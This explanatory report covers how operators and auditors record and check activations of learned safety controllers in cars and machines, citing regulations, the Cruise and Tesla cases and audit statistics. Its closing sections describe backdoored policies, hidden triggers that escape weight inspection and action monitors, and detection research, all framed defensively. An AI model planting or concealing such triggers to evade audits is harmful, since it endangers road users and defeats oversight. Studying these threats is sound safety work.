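In the third case, the car has a supervisor that uses a separate radar. A person with an umbrella steps off the kerb, the network's score stays at 0.2, and the supervisor stops the car in time. PRC-004 judges protective equipment as a set, so a failed component does not count as a misoperation if the others did the job correctly. That is reasonable for a grid owner who wants to know whether the line was protected, but for a learned controller it would hide useful evidence, because each rescue shows what the network has failed to learn. The operator should record a correct activation for the car and a missed activation for the network.

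The grid standard also separates unnecessary trips that happen during a real fault elsewhere from those that happen when nothing is wrong. The guardrail case is like a trip when nothing is wrong. Cruise's pull-over is like a trip during a real fault, because there was a real emergency and the software responded to it wrongly. The Cruise incident also needs two entries, one for the missed activation of the emergency stop and one for the false activation of the pull-over.

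An activation in the undecided band fits none of the categories, but the operator should still count it. The band is too wide if it contains many of the activations that trouble drivers.

PRC-004's review requirement is also worth copying. Owners must review what their equipment did when a breaker operated, whether or not anyone was harmed, and a plan to correct a misoperation must consider whether the same problem exists at other sites. Most legal duties on learned controllers, by contrast, begin only when something serious has happened.

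### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including learned safety components in electricity, gas or water supply and in products such as lifts. The Act lists cars and aircraft separately, so the articles below do not apply to them directly, and they are covered by their own sectors' laws instead.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. In the 2024 text, their main duties are these:

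- Article 11: the provider must write technical documentation before sale, including the system's general logic, main design choices and test results.
- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life.
- Articles 19 and 26: the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26: a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.
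- Article 73: the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

A provider that cannot finish its analysis in time may send an incomplete report and complete it later, which suits the staged report proposed above. During its investigation, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes before telling the authorities. For a learned controller, the safest course is to archive the weights before anyone retrains it.

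Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as gas supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is unclear how much these duties will reveal about a trigger. "General logic" could mean a full trigger specification or a paragraph about neural networks. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks, but for most systems it does not list the fields to record, so a provider might argue that recording when a valve closed is enough. The international logging standard still in preparation may narrow that choice. Article 73 covers serious harm, so a controller that shuts a gas valve without cause every week but hurts nobody may never appear in a report.

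### Machinery: two logs with different lives

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery such as factory robots, but not cars or aircraft, and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires two kinds of log.

| | Intervention and version log | Decision log |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | All within the regulation | Those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed for some autonomy |
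| Contents | Data about interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems |
| Kept for | Five years after the upload | One year after collection |

Only the decision log can show why a robot stopped, or failed to stop, when a worker reached into its path. "Intervention" probably means someone interfering with the machine's hardware or software, not an action by the safety system, because another section of the annex uses the word that way.

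The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A camera system that keeps learning in the factory plainly qualifies. A manufacturer whose network stopped learning before sale could argue that its system does not qualify and needs only the intervention and version log. That would be odd, because it is hard to tell what triggers a trained network whether or not it is still learning. Until a court or the European Commission decides, manufacturers would do better to record the system's decisions as well.

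The retention periods can also end while the records are still needed. If a robot injures a worker in March 2028 and an inspector asks for the data in May 2029, the maker can lawfully have deleted the decision data two months earlier. The five-year period for software starts at the upload, so the log of an upload in February 2027 can expire in 2032 even if the robot still runs that version. However, the machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at all times.

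Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions do not give an injured worker or an insurer the right to see the logs.

Other parts of section 1.2.1 come closer to requiring a trigger specification. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space. A separate clause requires such machines, where relevant, to tell operators what they will do and why, and a manufacturer can hardly design that message without knowing the trigger.

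Before the Omnibus, a robot with a learned safety function could have been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation). In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act. For up to 18 months after January 2027, the requirements for the two logs described above may be the most specific recording rules for a learned safety function in a machine.

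### UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force

The UN's vehicle-rules forum voted for Regulation 185, on automated driving, in June 2026, but the regulation is not yet law. On 30 July, the UN notified the countries that are party to its 1958 agreement on vehicle rules (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it will enter into force that day, but it will not bind countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it from that date.

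As of December 2026, the text is still legally a draft, and manufacturers cannot yet obtain approval under it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the vehicles the text covers, from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries, and notes late changes to its fallback rules.

A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, comes under a separate 1998 agreement. A country that votes for such a regulation must start its own process for making it national law, but can still decide against it. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so neither text will bind an American operator unless NHTSA makes a rule.

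The UN approach requires approval before sale, then requires the manufacturer to monitor how its vehicles perform on the road and report safety-related occurrences to the authority that approved them. This could reveal more about triggers than crash reports do, because the authority will already have a description of how the system should behave and can compare each report with it. Much depends on how authorities interpret the requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the guidance for both texts is still a draft, with a vote possible in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for several weeks before the guidance is ready.

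### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

The United States relies on the Standing General Order under which Cruise reported. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Automatic emergency braking alone fits neither category, so the order would not cover a false activation in the fictional car, even if another car rear-ended it.

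An amendment to NHTSA's order that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, and American law protects companies from penalties for ignoring a federal request for information that lacks valid approval. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May, NHTSA asked the office to reinstate its approval for three years, with changes that reduce the burden and concentrate on "safety critical information". The comment period on that request closed on 25 June. Companies should confirm the order's approval and current wording before relying on an old reporting procedure.

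A reporting duty triggered only by crashes misses most activations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the Cruise investigation after the company had ceased business, states that the agency opened the case based on two crash reports and two incidents that members of the public had posted. NHTSA later analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified from its own records. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision. Cruise therefore had records of more than 200 pedestrian conflicts for every collision, and NHTSA obtained them only by investigating.

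### What each duty reveals

| Duty | Position in December 2026 | What an authority can learn about the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | General logic from the documentation; individual activations if the provider chose to log enough; a report only after serious harm |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Safety software versions; reasons for decisions if the machine counts as self-evolving; both on request |
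| UN Regulation 185 | Open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Expected behaviour at approval, and safety-related occurrences afterwards |
| Standing General Order | Amended in 2025; renewal of approval requested in 2026 | What the vehicle did in a crash; the condition only if the company explains it |

None of these duties currently clearly requires all six entries. The specified condition is most often missing, and without it an official cannot tell a faulty activation from one the designer intended. An operator that keeps a trigger specification can supply this condition under any of the four duties.

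### Burden and confidentiality

Companies have serious objections to reporting more, including the amount of work. The fictional specification allows 30,000 false activations a year in a fleet of a million cars. If each report took two hours, reporting them all would take 60,000 hours a year, or about 35 full-time employees. Officials would struggle to read so many reports, most of which would describe the same few shadows and guardrails.

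This is a good argument against writing a full report for every activation, but it does not justify leaving harmless ones unreported. Software can sort most activations into the grid-style categories and send monthly totals for each version. Staff would then write full reports only for injuries, for missed or late activations, and for the first case of each new cause. If the 30,000 false activations had 50 causes, the company would write 50 full reports about them instead of 30,000.

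Companies also fear giving away their designs. A rival could learn from a detailed trigger specification, and a vandal could use one to make cars brake. NHTSA's order has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. These are the parts of the form that reveal the most about a trigger. In the public copy of Exponent's analysis in Cruise's filing, much of the section on how the software assessed a collision is redacted.

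The recall report told the public the essential condition in one sentence, without giving any thresholds. This suggests that the regulator should receive the exact values, and the public should receive the category, a version number and the condition in plain words. A version number reveals almost nothing about the design, but it lets outsiders see whether different crashes involved the same release.

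Reports can hurt a company's reputation and help people who sue it. In its notes for an October 2023 meeting with NHTSA, Cruise called such investigations "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". These risks give companies a motive to write as little as possible, and a regulator that punishes every mistake in an early report will strengthen that motive. Regulators can reduce it by accepting "unknown" in a first report and penalizing companies only for leaving out facts they knew.

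Short deadlines can produce bad reports too, and extending them from one day to five gives engineers time to read the logs. More time might not have helped Cruise, because its staff had access to the full video at 6:28 on the morning after the collision, eight hours before the company filed its first report.

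## How does an auditor check the records, and can hidden triggers be ruled out?

An auditor tries to establish whether the records as a whole fairly describe when the controller acts, whereas a crash investigator starts from one event. To do this, the auditor compares the trigger specification, the logs and the controller's actual behaviour. The examples use the fictional car with pedestrian braking.

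| Comparison | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Specification and logs | The log contains braking at 8 km/h, but the specification rules it out at 10 km/h or less |
| Logs and controller | The auditor replays a logged activation and the controller does not brake |
| Specification and controller | The car brakes for a guardrail on a test track, though the log contains no such case |

### Going through the records

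The auditor first confirms which version the cars are running, ideally by reading the weights, threshold file and calibration from a random selection of cars and comparing the hashes with those of the approved version. This is safer than relying on a file on the manufacturer's server, which shows only what the manufacturer meant to install.

The auditor next checks random samples of activations and non-activations. The auditor should draw the record numbers, because an operator who chooses the sample can leave out awkward cases. Non-activations can come from the randomly saved windows of driving and from recordings of moments when the driver braked hard and the car did nothing. The auditor replays each case, and someone who has not seen what the car did should decide whether the situation was in the must-act region, the must-not-act region or the undecided band, since knowing what the car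 did could influence that judgement.

The auditor then compares observed rates with expected ones. Suppose the fleet drove 20 million km in the audit period. The specification predicts one activation per 50,000 km, or 400 in all, and allows 40 false ones. A log with exactly 400 activations would match the predicted total even if half of them were false.

The auditor should be able to trace each change to the specification to a test and an approval, both dated before the release. The auditor should also read the test. For example, version 6 of the fictional specification added a third frame, and a test report that relied on multiplying single-frame error rates would be poor support for that change.

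An auditor should review overrides and inhibited activations separately. If drivers floored the accelerator during 30 of the 400 activations, many of those 30 were probably false. If towing mode prevented braking in cars that have no tow bar, a switch or a setting is faulty.

Finally, the auditor tests whether the log is complete. Numbered records reveal deletions but not events that the recorder never saved. To look for these, the auditor can drive a few cars at a mannequin on a test track and check that every activation reaches the log. The auditor can also compare the log with an independent list. If insurers' files mention 20 occasions when cars braked by themselves, and the log contains 18 of them, the log seems to hold about 90 per cent of activations. With 400 activations logged, the true number would be nearer 400 / 0.9 = 444. This assumes that the recorder is as likely to save an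 ordinary activation as one that led to an insurance claim, but it may be less likely to save ordinary ones.

### Three unexplained activations in a sample of 60

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 400 logged activations at random and cannot explain three of them, because the replay failed or the record did not meet the specified condition. That is 5 per cent of the sample, which suggests about 20 unexplained activations in the whole log. A confidence interval shows how far off this estimate could be.

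If *K* of the 400 activations are unexplained, the probability that the sample contains exactly *x* of them is

C(*K*, *x*) × C(400 − *K*, 60 − *x*) / C(400, 60)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *K* = 4, a sample would contain three or more only 1.2 per cent of the time. With *K* = 54, it would contain three or fewer only 2.2 per cent of the time. Excluding values of *K* that make the result this unlikely (below 2.5 per cent on either side) leaves a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 53 unexplained activations.

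The auditor may conclude that the problem probably extends beyond the three cases in the sample, but not that 5 per cent of activations are false, because an unexplained activation may have been justified but badly recorded. Even if all the unexplained activations were false, the sample could not show whether the fleet exceeded its allowance of 40, because 40 lies inside the interval. A sample of 200 with ten unexplained cases would lower the upper end of the interval to about 31. The auditor cannot learn anything about activations missing from the log by sampling it.

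The three cases may be more informative than the interval. In one, the recording might start too late to restore the controller's memory, which is a fault in the recorder. In another, the car might have been running threshold file 11 instead of 12. The auditor should then search for every car with the old file rather than estimate their number from one case. If the third has a complete record and the right version but still fails to replay, engineers have to investigate the controller and the replay tool.

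### Who holds the model, the logs and the tools?

An auditor must be independent of whoever approved the specification. Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence, as the criticism of Cruise's law firm showed. The auditor's access also affects what they can establish.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Which version is in the cars; what happened on the road; inputs nobody tried |
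| Queries and logs | Whether logged activations replay | Whether the log is complete; whether the replayed model is the one in the cars |
| Logs, weights, code and cars | The deployed version; proofs about small networks | Whether the training was honest |
| All of these, plus training data and records | Whether the stated data and code produced the weights | Whether the data contain errors or tampering that nobody noticed |

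An auditor with only query access sends inputs to the operator's computer and receives actions. The operator could answer with a different model from the one in its cars, and the auditor would have no way to tell.

The operator may lack access too, if it bought the network from a supplier. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for recruitment software under the EU's AI Act. The company that builds the final system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's supplier may hold the technical information needed to demonstrate it. A manufacturer of brakes or medical devices should therefore secure access for its auditors in the purchase contract.

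### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left the road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had looked away to pick up his phone. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), the car gave no alert and its automatic emergency braking did not activate, although the car had correctly detected that it was leaving the drivable area.

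The collision snapshot, Tesla's record of what the cameras detected, was the subject of a long dispute. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui, Washington Post) traces the file through the court records. The car uploaded it immediately after the crash, Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Electrek (2025), which is sharply critical of Tesla's conduct, reports that the upload happened within about three minutes of the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. An Autopilot engineer's testimony indicated that someone had probably deleted the copy in the central database, but the company later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

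Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the computer on can start a software update, which puts deleted files at risk. In 2024 a hacker working for the plaintiffs opposed Tesla's proposal to switch it on. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes found the data and the server's confirmation.

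The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. To classify the event, an auditor would need, besides the snapshot, a specification of when the car should warn or brake and a record of any conditions that inhibited warning or braking.

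A jury found Tesla 33 per cent liable in 2025 and ordered it to pay $243 million. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made it pay what the plaintiffs had spent to retrieve it. The verdict is still under appeal. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs defended it in September 2026. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla asked the appeals court in November to vacate it, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

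Whoever was at fault, the case suggests that an auditor should make a forensic copy before anyone switches on a damaged computer. The auditor should also ask for the server's list of uploads as well as the files, since a confirmation message can prove that a missing file once existed. Access to the data should not depend on a hacker. Fortune (2018) reported that investigators of an earlier fatal Tesla crash needed the company's help to read its proprietary data format. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A legal or contractual right to the data would be a better remedy than looser controls, because tight controls can also keep out thieves and forgers.

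### Backdoors in learned policies

If one of the 400 activations came from a hidden trigger, a sample of 60 would include it only 15 per cent of the time. Even a perfect log contains only what has already happened, so the auditor has to look in the controller for a hidden trigger that has never fired.

A backdoor switches a learned policy to harmful behaviour when its trigger appears. The trigger may be a small patch in a single image. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it may also be a sequence of another agent's movements that takes many steps to complete. Testing images one at a time would miss such a sequence.

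Plan2Cleanse searches for such sequences using only a simulator and query access to the policy. It tries different opponent movements, continues with those that make the policy perform badly, and replays the most damaging ones to confirm that they work reliably. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method from 2023.

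| Policy with a known backdoor | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated humanoid in a race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Simulated four-legged robot in a race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Wireless network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

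The search found no triggers in clean policies, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot cover every sequence and may miss rare triggers. The search also needs a simulator that reproduces the trigger and a performance measure that falls when the backdoor is active.

A search that finds nothing is therefore only limited evidence that a policy has no backdoor. If one supplied policy in 100 has a backdoor of the hardest kind in the table, such a search lowers the chance that a given policy has one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 375. An attacker who knows the search method may be able to build a backdoor that is harder to find than those in the test.

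### Watching for unusual actions

Another approach is to monitor the policy in use. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability that a policy gives each action with its usual value in clean runs. For a policy with a fixed list of actions, the score at each moment is

½ × Σ ((*p*<sub>k</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>) / σ<sub>k</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>k</sub> is the current probability of action *k*, and μ<sub>k</sub> and σ<sub>k</sub> are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a policy can only brake or coast, and normally gives braking a probability of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If that rises to 0.05, each of the two probabilities is three standard deviations from its mean, and the score is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9. The car need not have braked for the score to rise.

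On four Atari games, a backdoored run had a better than 90 per cent chance of getting a higher detector score than a clean one (an "AUC" above 0.90). The alarm threshold is set so that 5 per cent of clean runs exceed it, so an operator with 1,000 clean runs a day could expect about 50 false alarms daily. The operator also needs a clean baseline, which is hard to get if the only copy of the policy came from the suspected supplier.

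Yu and colleagues also tested older defences against newer attacks. BIRD, an older defence, restored 88 per cent of the performance lost to ordinary backdoors, but only 64 per cent when the attacker had limited the changes in reward that such defences look for. BehaviorGuard restored performance fully in the same test. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who keep their policy's action probabilities close to normal, and it could likewise be less effective against them.

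The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, that covered images, text and reinforcement learning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to inspect a trained model. Statistical analysis of the weights is fast and works best on small models when clean examples are available for comparison. Working backwards to reconstruct the trigger takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests. Methods that worked in one field often failed in another, and the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved.

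The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. An auditor who finds that a car ignores pedestrians beside a certain advertisement may never learn whether anyone planted the flaw, but the manufacturer has to correct it either way.

### What "undetectable" means

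*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape any practical test. The paper considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

| Auditor's access | Result | Assumption |
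|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier can have a counterpart with a backdoor, and no efficient method finds even one input on which the two differ | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data | For two particular training methods, no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one | Certain problems, from lattices and from finding hidden structure in random data, are hard to solve |

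Queries cannot rule out a hidden trigger. In a simplified case, a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret 128-bit code, and an auditor who tried a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. More surprisingly, even an auditor with full access, who can read every weight, cannot tell whether the model has a hidden trigger.

Those results covered networks with at most one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions:

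- The first layer compresses the input with fixed random numbers that training does not change.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in input cannot cause very large changes in output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

In such a network, the secret key lets its holder find pairs of very different inputs that give almost the same output, which could make a dangerous scene look like a harmless one. The backdoored and clean networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart, because clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, though nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest trainer differs from an honest one in holding the key, and an auditor cannot detect that by inspecting the weights.

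These proofs give reason to doubt the claim by Yu and colleagues that backdoored policies inevitably leave traces in their actions, though the claim may hold for the attacks they tested.

The results have important limits for a real braking or flight controller. Goldwasser and colleagues studied classifiers, not policies that act repeatedly, and ordinary driving networks do not usually keep their first layer random. The attacker must also be able to supply a precisely altered input, which is easy with a loan application but much harder with a road scene that reaches the network through a moving camera. Although undetectable backdoors exist, the ones an attacker actually uses may still be detectable, as TrojAI's results show. Still, the proofs rule out a general method for certifying that a network from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor, even if the auditor has the weights.

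Whether an auditor can find a hidden trigger also depends on who could have tampered with the controller. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the training examples. If training can teach the network to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender can learn it with the same training procedure. The defender needs full access to the model and as many correctly labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. Tests on four language models supported the argument. An auditor rarely has triggered inputs before an incident, so the result is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one. It does not apply to a trainer who can alter the weights or the random numbers directly.

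### Defences that do not depend on detection

Since no search can settle the matter, an operator should rely partly on defences that work whether or not anyone finds a trigger.

An auditor can check provenance, the record of where the data and weights came from and who could change them. With the archived data, code and random numbers, an independent team can repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. If the hardware gives repeatable results, a match shows that nobody changed the weights after training, but not that the data were sound. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the customer should supply or verify the random numbers, because their backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with full access to the model depend on tampering with those numbers. They say such checks work best when the trainer supplies only computing power. If the customer is also paying for expertise in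 designing the training, it is much harder to say what honest training would have looked like.

An operator can also retrain the network from scratch on data it trusts, which discards any tampering with the old weights. Briefly training the existing network further takes less computation but is less reliable, because some backdoors survive it, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed. Either way, the operator has to test the trigger again.

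Preimage checks offer a stronger guarantee for small networks with a few physical inputs. If a check proves that the network acts on every input in a region, that region contains no hidden exceptions, whether planted or accidental. This is consistent with the undetectability results, which concern methods that remain fast as networks grow. Exhaustive analysis can be much slower than those methods and still finish when the network is small.

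Limiting a learned controller's actions reduces the harm a hidden trigger can do, even if nobody can analyse the network. A trigger can change when the controller commands braking, but it cannot change a separate supervisor's rules for passing on that command or braking without it. Suppose the supervisor limits braking to 3 m/s² unless a separate radar confirms an obstacle. If the road ahead is clear, a hidden trigger could then slow a car from 30 to 27 m/s in one second, but could not make it brake at 9 m/s² with a lorry behind it. If the radar confirms an obstacle and the controller does not command braking, the supervisor brakes.

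This protection fails if the attacker can also change the supervisor or feed it false measurements. The operator should obtain the supervisor from a different supplier, or at least give different people the right to change it. The operator should also audit the supervisor's version and logs separately.
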